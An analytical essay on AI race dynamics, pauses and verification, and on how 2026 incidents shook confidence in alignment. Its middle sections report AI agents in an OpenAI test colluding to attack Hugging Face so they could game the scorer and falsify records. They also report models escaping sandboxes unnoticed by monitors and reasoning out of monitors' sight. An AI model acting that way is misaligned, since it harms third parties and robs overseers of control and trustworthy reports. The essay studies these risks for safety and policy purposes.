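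A leader that pauses to work on alignment may not reassure its rivals, because from outside, a laboratory that has stopped releasing models while it makes them safe looks much like one that is secretly finishing a weapon. A longer lead gives it more time for alignment but also gives others more reason to attack before it resumes. It can reduce this danger by letting foreign inspectors see what it is doing, although that would also reveal how far ahead it is.

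Aguirre concludes that nobody should build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely and can govern it. He proposes hard limits on the computing power for training and running AI, strict liability for the most dangerous systems, and a shift towards tool AI, which Tegmark also favours. He also thinks that many of the dangers would remain even if alignment were solved, and that a superintelligence would take power from its owners rather than give it to them.

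### One lead, two endings

The AI Futures Project has written two scenarios about this problem. In one, *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional American company finds signs that its best AI is deceiving it, while a Chinese rival is only a couple of months behind. The scenario then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the company keeps using the AI, which builds a successor loyal to itself and eventually kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the company goes back to systems it can understand better and brings in outside researchers. The government helps it stay ahead by giving it computing power from other American companies. The company aligns a superintelligence, which then makes a deal with China's.

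The slowdown ending is close to the outcome that safe-first advocates hope for, but to reach it the leader must notice the problem, give up its best system with a rival close behind, and find a solution within months. Even then, a small group ends up with enormous power. The writers said this ending relied on optimistic assumptions about alignment.

In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), the extra time comes from decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project says it is recommending this scenario, not predicting it, and Scott Alexander calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Leaders in the scenario have ten years to work on alignment, while those in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* have months.

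Neither scenario is evidence that its plan would work, because the writers decided whether the researchers would find a solution and whether China would keep its word. The same group wrote both, so the change from one to the other reflects its own thinking. Scenarios like these are useful mainly for finding steps that a short argument leaves out, such as how an American company would get more computing power halfway through a slowdown.

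### When is a lead long enough?

The main objection to relying on a lead is that leaders rarely feel far enough ahead to slow down for safety. A developer doesn't know exactly how close its rival is or how long alignment will take, so it can always find a reason to go a little further first. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". He was warning against a close race, but a leader who believes this also has a safety reason to postpone slowing down. Amodei told ChinaTalk that people who say China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down are "absolutely correct". The teams in the *Intelligence Rising* games didn't hold back at the end.

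Companies have begun to accept small delays, but Lifland's estimates suggest that these achieve little. Starting a large training run six weeks late delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If a company waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research, the full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposed in November would delay it by about two months. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, but they fall far short of the year or two that Amodei wants and the many years that Lifland wants.

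An agreement could provide much more time, because it would slow the rival too. A rival four months behind at full speed would need 16 months to catch up at a quarter of that speed, and if both sides stop, neither has a deadline. Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if that fails and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

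A lead is still useful if both sides agree to pause, because it protects the leader if the rival cheats. Suppose the leader is four months ahead when both sides stop, and the rival secretly starts again. If inspectors discover this within two months and the leader needs another month to get back to full speed, it is still ahead. Even a lead much too short for solving alignment can therefore make a pause fairly safe for the leader. This is also a reason to take theft seriously, because a rival that steals the leader's best model on the first day removes that protection.

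This works only if inspections are good enough. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

The side that is behind needs inspections even more. If the United States cheats, China starts four months behind and may never catch up. Tighter chip controls would improve American insurance but worsen China's position, so they could make China less willing to sign unless the United States offered to relax them in return. The evaluators in Amodei's first step might help, since they would already be inside American laboratories and could confirm a slowdown. But China would have to trust their reports or send its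 own inspectors, and an American company worried about espionage won't want to let Chinese inspectors in.

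## What happens when confidence in alignment falls?

The plans for using a lead to make AI safe assume that a developer with enough time will learn how to do it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents got out of control during tests at several companies, and many people in the industry became less sure of that assumption. If developers race because they believe they can control what they build, the incidents should have made them less eager to race. But AI progress also sped up and public alarm grew in the same months, and either could have changed what the companies did, so the year is only a partial test of whether that belief drives the race.

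### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 8, OpenAI began a hacking test with tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone and break into practice software through one specified weakness. Perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from another safety group, Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

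The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack spread, over 90% quickly joined it anyway. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the group. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though the falsifications the investigators found were only small trials.

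Some of this is less alarming than it sounds. About 95% of the agents ran on a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Whenever the investigators saw agents planning to falsify records, the agents aimed to trick the automated scorer, not a person. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the agents followed a rule against manipulating people.

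But the other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already available to the public. The agents understood what OpenAI wanted and went ahead with the attack anyway, so OpenAI has to change what they are inclined to do. That is much harder than giving clearer instructions, which might have been enough to prevent the attack if the agents had misunderstood.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

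A supporter of the safe-first argument would struggle to blame one careless company. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

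### Clean tests became less reassuring

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on September 6, 2026, Pachocki explains why such failures are hard to rule out. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, so they have to check by observation. He thinks the ability to check is arguably even more important than the alignment methods themselves. OpenAI's main way of checking is to read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but he said OpenAI could rely on this less and less.

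AISI reached a similar conclusion on December 2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some properties that let people monitor AI are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can, without writing down any reasoning, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model that AISI had tested before could do this with problems that would take the student more than about six minutes.

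AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what a model can reach. A monitor watched the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs in the weakest sandbox. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

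A developer can become less confident in alignment without seeing any new failures. If a new model is harder to monitor, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment, even though its aims may be no worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance a new model would misbehave if it could get away with it, and that the developer tests it and sees nothing wrong. If the monitor would expose 85% of such models, the chance that this one has a hidden problem falls to about 4%. If the monitor would expose only 55%, the chance falls to about 10%.

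### What people close to the work believe

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a September post that the company had no plan yet for superintelligence and that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces both posts.

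Hubinger's estimate includes the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence in time, so it understates the risk of losing control if one is built. If he thought there was a 70% chance of superintelligence within the decade, an overall risk of 10% would mean a risk of about 14% if it was built. In the earlier table, holding back together was already the better choice at a 10% risk for anyone who thought losing control would be at least four times as bad as winning would be good. Hubinger still works at a company that builds these systems, which makes sense if he expects others to build them anyway.

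Other researchers were worried long before the incidents. Smith notes that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad was 5–10%, depending on how the question was worded, and the average was 15–20%. The survey shows that many people in the field were already building AI despite estimating a risk that would be unacceptable in aviation, but it can't show that confidence fell in 2026.

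There is better evidence of a change inside the companies. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. The unnamed sources chose to talk to a reporter, so they may have been more worried than their colleagues.

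Pachocki also gives reasons for optimism. He says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol because of methods OpenAI had been developing for a long time. He hopes to improve monitoring by training monitors that examine a model's internal workings as well as its written reasoning. He also points out that some of the best alignment methods came from work on making AI more capable. But he accepts that alignment may not outpace intelligence by enough, and AISI's results suggest that monitoring, at least, has been falling behind.

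Some sceptics doubt that the danger is near. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Such failed predictions are a good reason to distrust anyone who gives a date, but a weaker reason to discount the incidents of 2026, which had already happened.

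### From July to November

In March, Axios ran a story headlined *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The first public sign of a change came on July 28, when employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). By August 2 it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Pachocki and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever (Willison, 2026).

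An early count, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), shows how support varied between companies:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These are low percentages, but Mowshowitz points out that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed. The statement also asked for so little that someone 95% confident in alignment could sign it as a precaution.

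In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had dangerous hacking abilities. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Anthropic, which had usually been the more cautious in public, said the same month that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Both statements appear in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

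In September, Pachocki went further and wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He said he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The copy of his post that Smith reproduces shows 170 million views. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but he didn't accuse them of faking it.

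Within days, Amodei published his call to slow down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the former head of DeepMind, quickly agreed. Senator Bernie Sanders began drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who worked on it.

Meanwhile, the companies continued most of their work. On September 1, about three weeks after news of the Astra delay, OpenAI had said it would soon release the model broadly, at first limiting its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic released new versions of its models, partly in response to complaints that they cost too much and refused too many legitimate requests. By late November, Anthropic had sold shares to the public and both companies had much stronger unreleased models.

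### Slower, but still ahead

The leaders mainly changed their minds about how fast to go. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies also had to slow the growth of capabilities. But he did not want to halt development or give up the American lead. Pachocki called racing forward at all costs "absurd". In the same essay, he wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believed this was the only way to remain at the frontier.

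Few people concluded that nobody can control advanced AI. Some employees who spoke to Mills wanted to stop training, and Sanders wanted to make everyone stop, but no head of a leading American company adopted either position.

The calculation used earlier predicts roughly this pattern. Suppose a developer puts its own chance of controlling a superintelligence at 80% and its rival's at 50%, and thinks loss of control would be as bad as winning would be good. It should break a joint pause, because 80% is above the 75% threshold. If an incident then shows that alignment is harder than everyone thought, and both chances fall by a fifth, to 64% and 40%, the developer should keep a joint pause. But if its rival is certain to race, it should still race too, because the ratio between their chances hasn't changed.

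Bad news about alignment in general therefore makes developers more willing to slow down together but does little to make any of them stop alone. Most of what the companies' leaders said in September was of this kind. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that Marks said commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors keep companies building.

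Bad news about only one company can instead give its rivals more reason to race. If Anthropic had decided that the Hugging Face attack showed only that OpenAI was careless, it would have had more reason to beat OpenAI. Amodei's advice to treat the attack as everyone's failure mattered for that reason, and the incidents in tests of Anthropic's own models made it hard for him to say anything else.

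### Were there other reasons to slow down?

Public pressure explains some of what happened in September but little of what happened before. The employee statement, the Astra delay and Pachocki's essay all came before Coxon's post. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face attack had started a broader shift in how the laboratories thought about scaling safely. Coxon's post may explain why the heads of rival companies agreed so quickly and publicly.

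Fear of regulation is harder to assess. On September 3, legislators who sponsored the strongest state laws on AI called the incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). A company that expects harsh rules might offer a mild slowdown to avoid them. But a company that feared regulation above all would probably have said it had fixed the problem, whereas the leaders said they hadn't and asked for rules.

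Critics reply that the companies wanted those rules because regulation would protect them from smaller competitors, and that frightening claims about a product make it sound powerful and raise the company's value. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* describes the companies warning about AI in June while releasing bigger models and filing to sell shares. This explanation doesn't fit Coxon well. He told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares were due to vest, and so had nothing to gain from raising its value (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026)). The employees who stayed had more to gain, although executives worried only about the share price would be unlikely to want their own head of alignment science to say that there was no plan.

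A joint slowdown can also serve companies' commercial interests. Amodei wrote that it would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows equally, the leaders keep their lead and may spend less on the race. Because a company gives up little by supporting a joint slowdown, its support is weak evidence of how worried it is.

The activities a company slows are a better indication of what it fears. A company worried about misuse, lawsuits or bad publicity would hold back a product but keep using the model internally. A company that feared losing control would also limit training and internal use, because an internal model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says Anthropic's August report described a "Model 2" that the company had no plans to release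 but was using heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. Anthropic said such experimental models were a normal part of its research. But a spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and doing so does little about the danger the Hugging Face attack revealed.

By this standard, the autumn delays to training at Anthropic and OpenAI are the best evidence that doubt about alignment changed behaviour, because neither delay helped sell anything. By Lifland's estimates, though, such delays gain very little time. Doubt about alignment probably made the companies slightly more restrained, and competition probably kept them from going further.

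### When would a company stop?

A company whose confidence kept falling would eventually have to consider stopping altogether. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own "as needed". Neither man said what observation would convince him that this was necessary.

A failed safety test is unlikely to lower confidence that alignment is solvable. When a model fails a test, researchers look for the cause, change the training and try again. This is sensible, because repeated attempts solve most engineering problems and each failure gives researchers something to work on. But it also lets people who believe alignment is solvable treat any number of failures as reasons for more research.

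They can do this rationally. Suppose a researcher is 80% sure that alignment is solvable and expects that, if it is, each year of work has a 20% chance of solving it. After five years of failure, she should still be about 57% sure. It would take 17 years of failure for her confidence to drop below 10%, and superintelligence might arrive long before that. A promise to stop once alignment looks infeasible would take effect far too late to help her. She would do better to promise to stop if the problem is still unsolved when models reach a certain level of ability.

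Repeated retraining can also make the test less reliable. Suppose that each time a model fails, retraining has a 30% chance of correcting the fault, a 30% chance of teaching the model to pass the test while keeping the fault, and a 40% chance of changing nothing. If the developer keeps retraining until the model passes, half of the models that pass will still be faulty. Better monitoring could tell the two kinds apart, but AISI found that monitoring is weakening.

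The response also depends on who decides whether a company's models are safe enough. At present, that is mostly the company's own executives, and employees of several companies told Mills they feared executives would put profits first or had lost touch with how serious the risks were. People who lose confidence may also leave, as Coxon did, leaving the decision to those who are still confident. Marks's remark that senior staff are generally more concerned is some evidence against this worry, but concerned people with a great deal of money at stake can still find reasons to wait for one more result before acting.

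Companies have a legal reason to keep their promises vague. According to a piece on AI safety by the design firm ZURB, a lawyer told TechCrunch that a company that breaks a very specific promise may face a claim for deceptive marketing. The same piece says a group called Guidelight AI Standards graded five laboratories on their published plans for containing an escaped AI. OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused some work and described what it did.

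AISI offers a better model. In August it reported that its agents had acted against real people during a test. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and named three changes to make before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designed the tests. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the changes and could resume most of its testing. Outsiders could compare what AISI did with what it had promised. But these changes made the agents easier to contain without changing what they were inclined to do, and a similar list of changes for alignment would be much harder to write.

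In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a first limit to how capable their models may become, and on what they must achieve before exceeding it, such as finding a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning. The limit would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Pachocki argues that perplexity tracks general intelligence. He also published some of OpenAI's own figures, although they give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress.

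A company that promises to stop if alignment proves infeasible can continue while the evidence is unclear, whereas under Pachocki's proposed limit it would have to wait until somebody reaches the milestone. The limit would also apply regardless of how confident each developer was in its own methods, so the most optimistic one could not proceed before the others.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out a practical problem: a model's log-perplexity depends on how its company splits text into tokens, the fragments that models read. Log-perplexity is the model's average surprise per token, so for the same total surprise, more tokens mean a lower average. Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000 words with a total surprise of 1,050 units. If one splits the words into 1,500 tokens and the other into 2,000, their averages are 0.70 and about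 0.53. With the limit at 0.6, only the second model would already have crossed it. Measuring surprise per letter would remove this difference, and Pachocki did say that the limit should use other measurements too.

A more serious difficulty is that the developers have not agreed to any limit, and a limit on American companies alone would last only as long as their lead over China.

### Frightening China too

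Smith's call to frighten China's leaders as well is one answer to this problem, and the calculation above supports it. Suppose American leaders put their chance of control at 64% and Chinese leaders put theirs at 80%, with loss of control still as bad as winning is good. The Americans would keep a joint pause, but the Chinese would break it. The Americans would foresee this and race despite their fears, because they would rather win than lose. A pause could hold if Chinese confidence also fell below 75%.

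The incidents may help bring that about. Phoenix reported AISI's findings to Chinese readers within a day, in considerable detail and with AISI's cautions intact. Chinese leaders would find transcripts of agents attacking an American company harder to dismiss than an essay by an American executive who also wants to cut off their supply of chips.

Trying to frighten China's leaders could also backfire. It requires persuading them both that superintelligence may come soon and that its makers may lose control of it. If they believe only the first part, they have a new reason to hurry. The Hugging Face transcripts could encourage this mistake, because they show how capable the American agents were as well as how badly they behaved.
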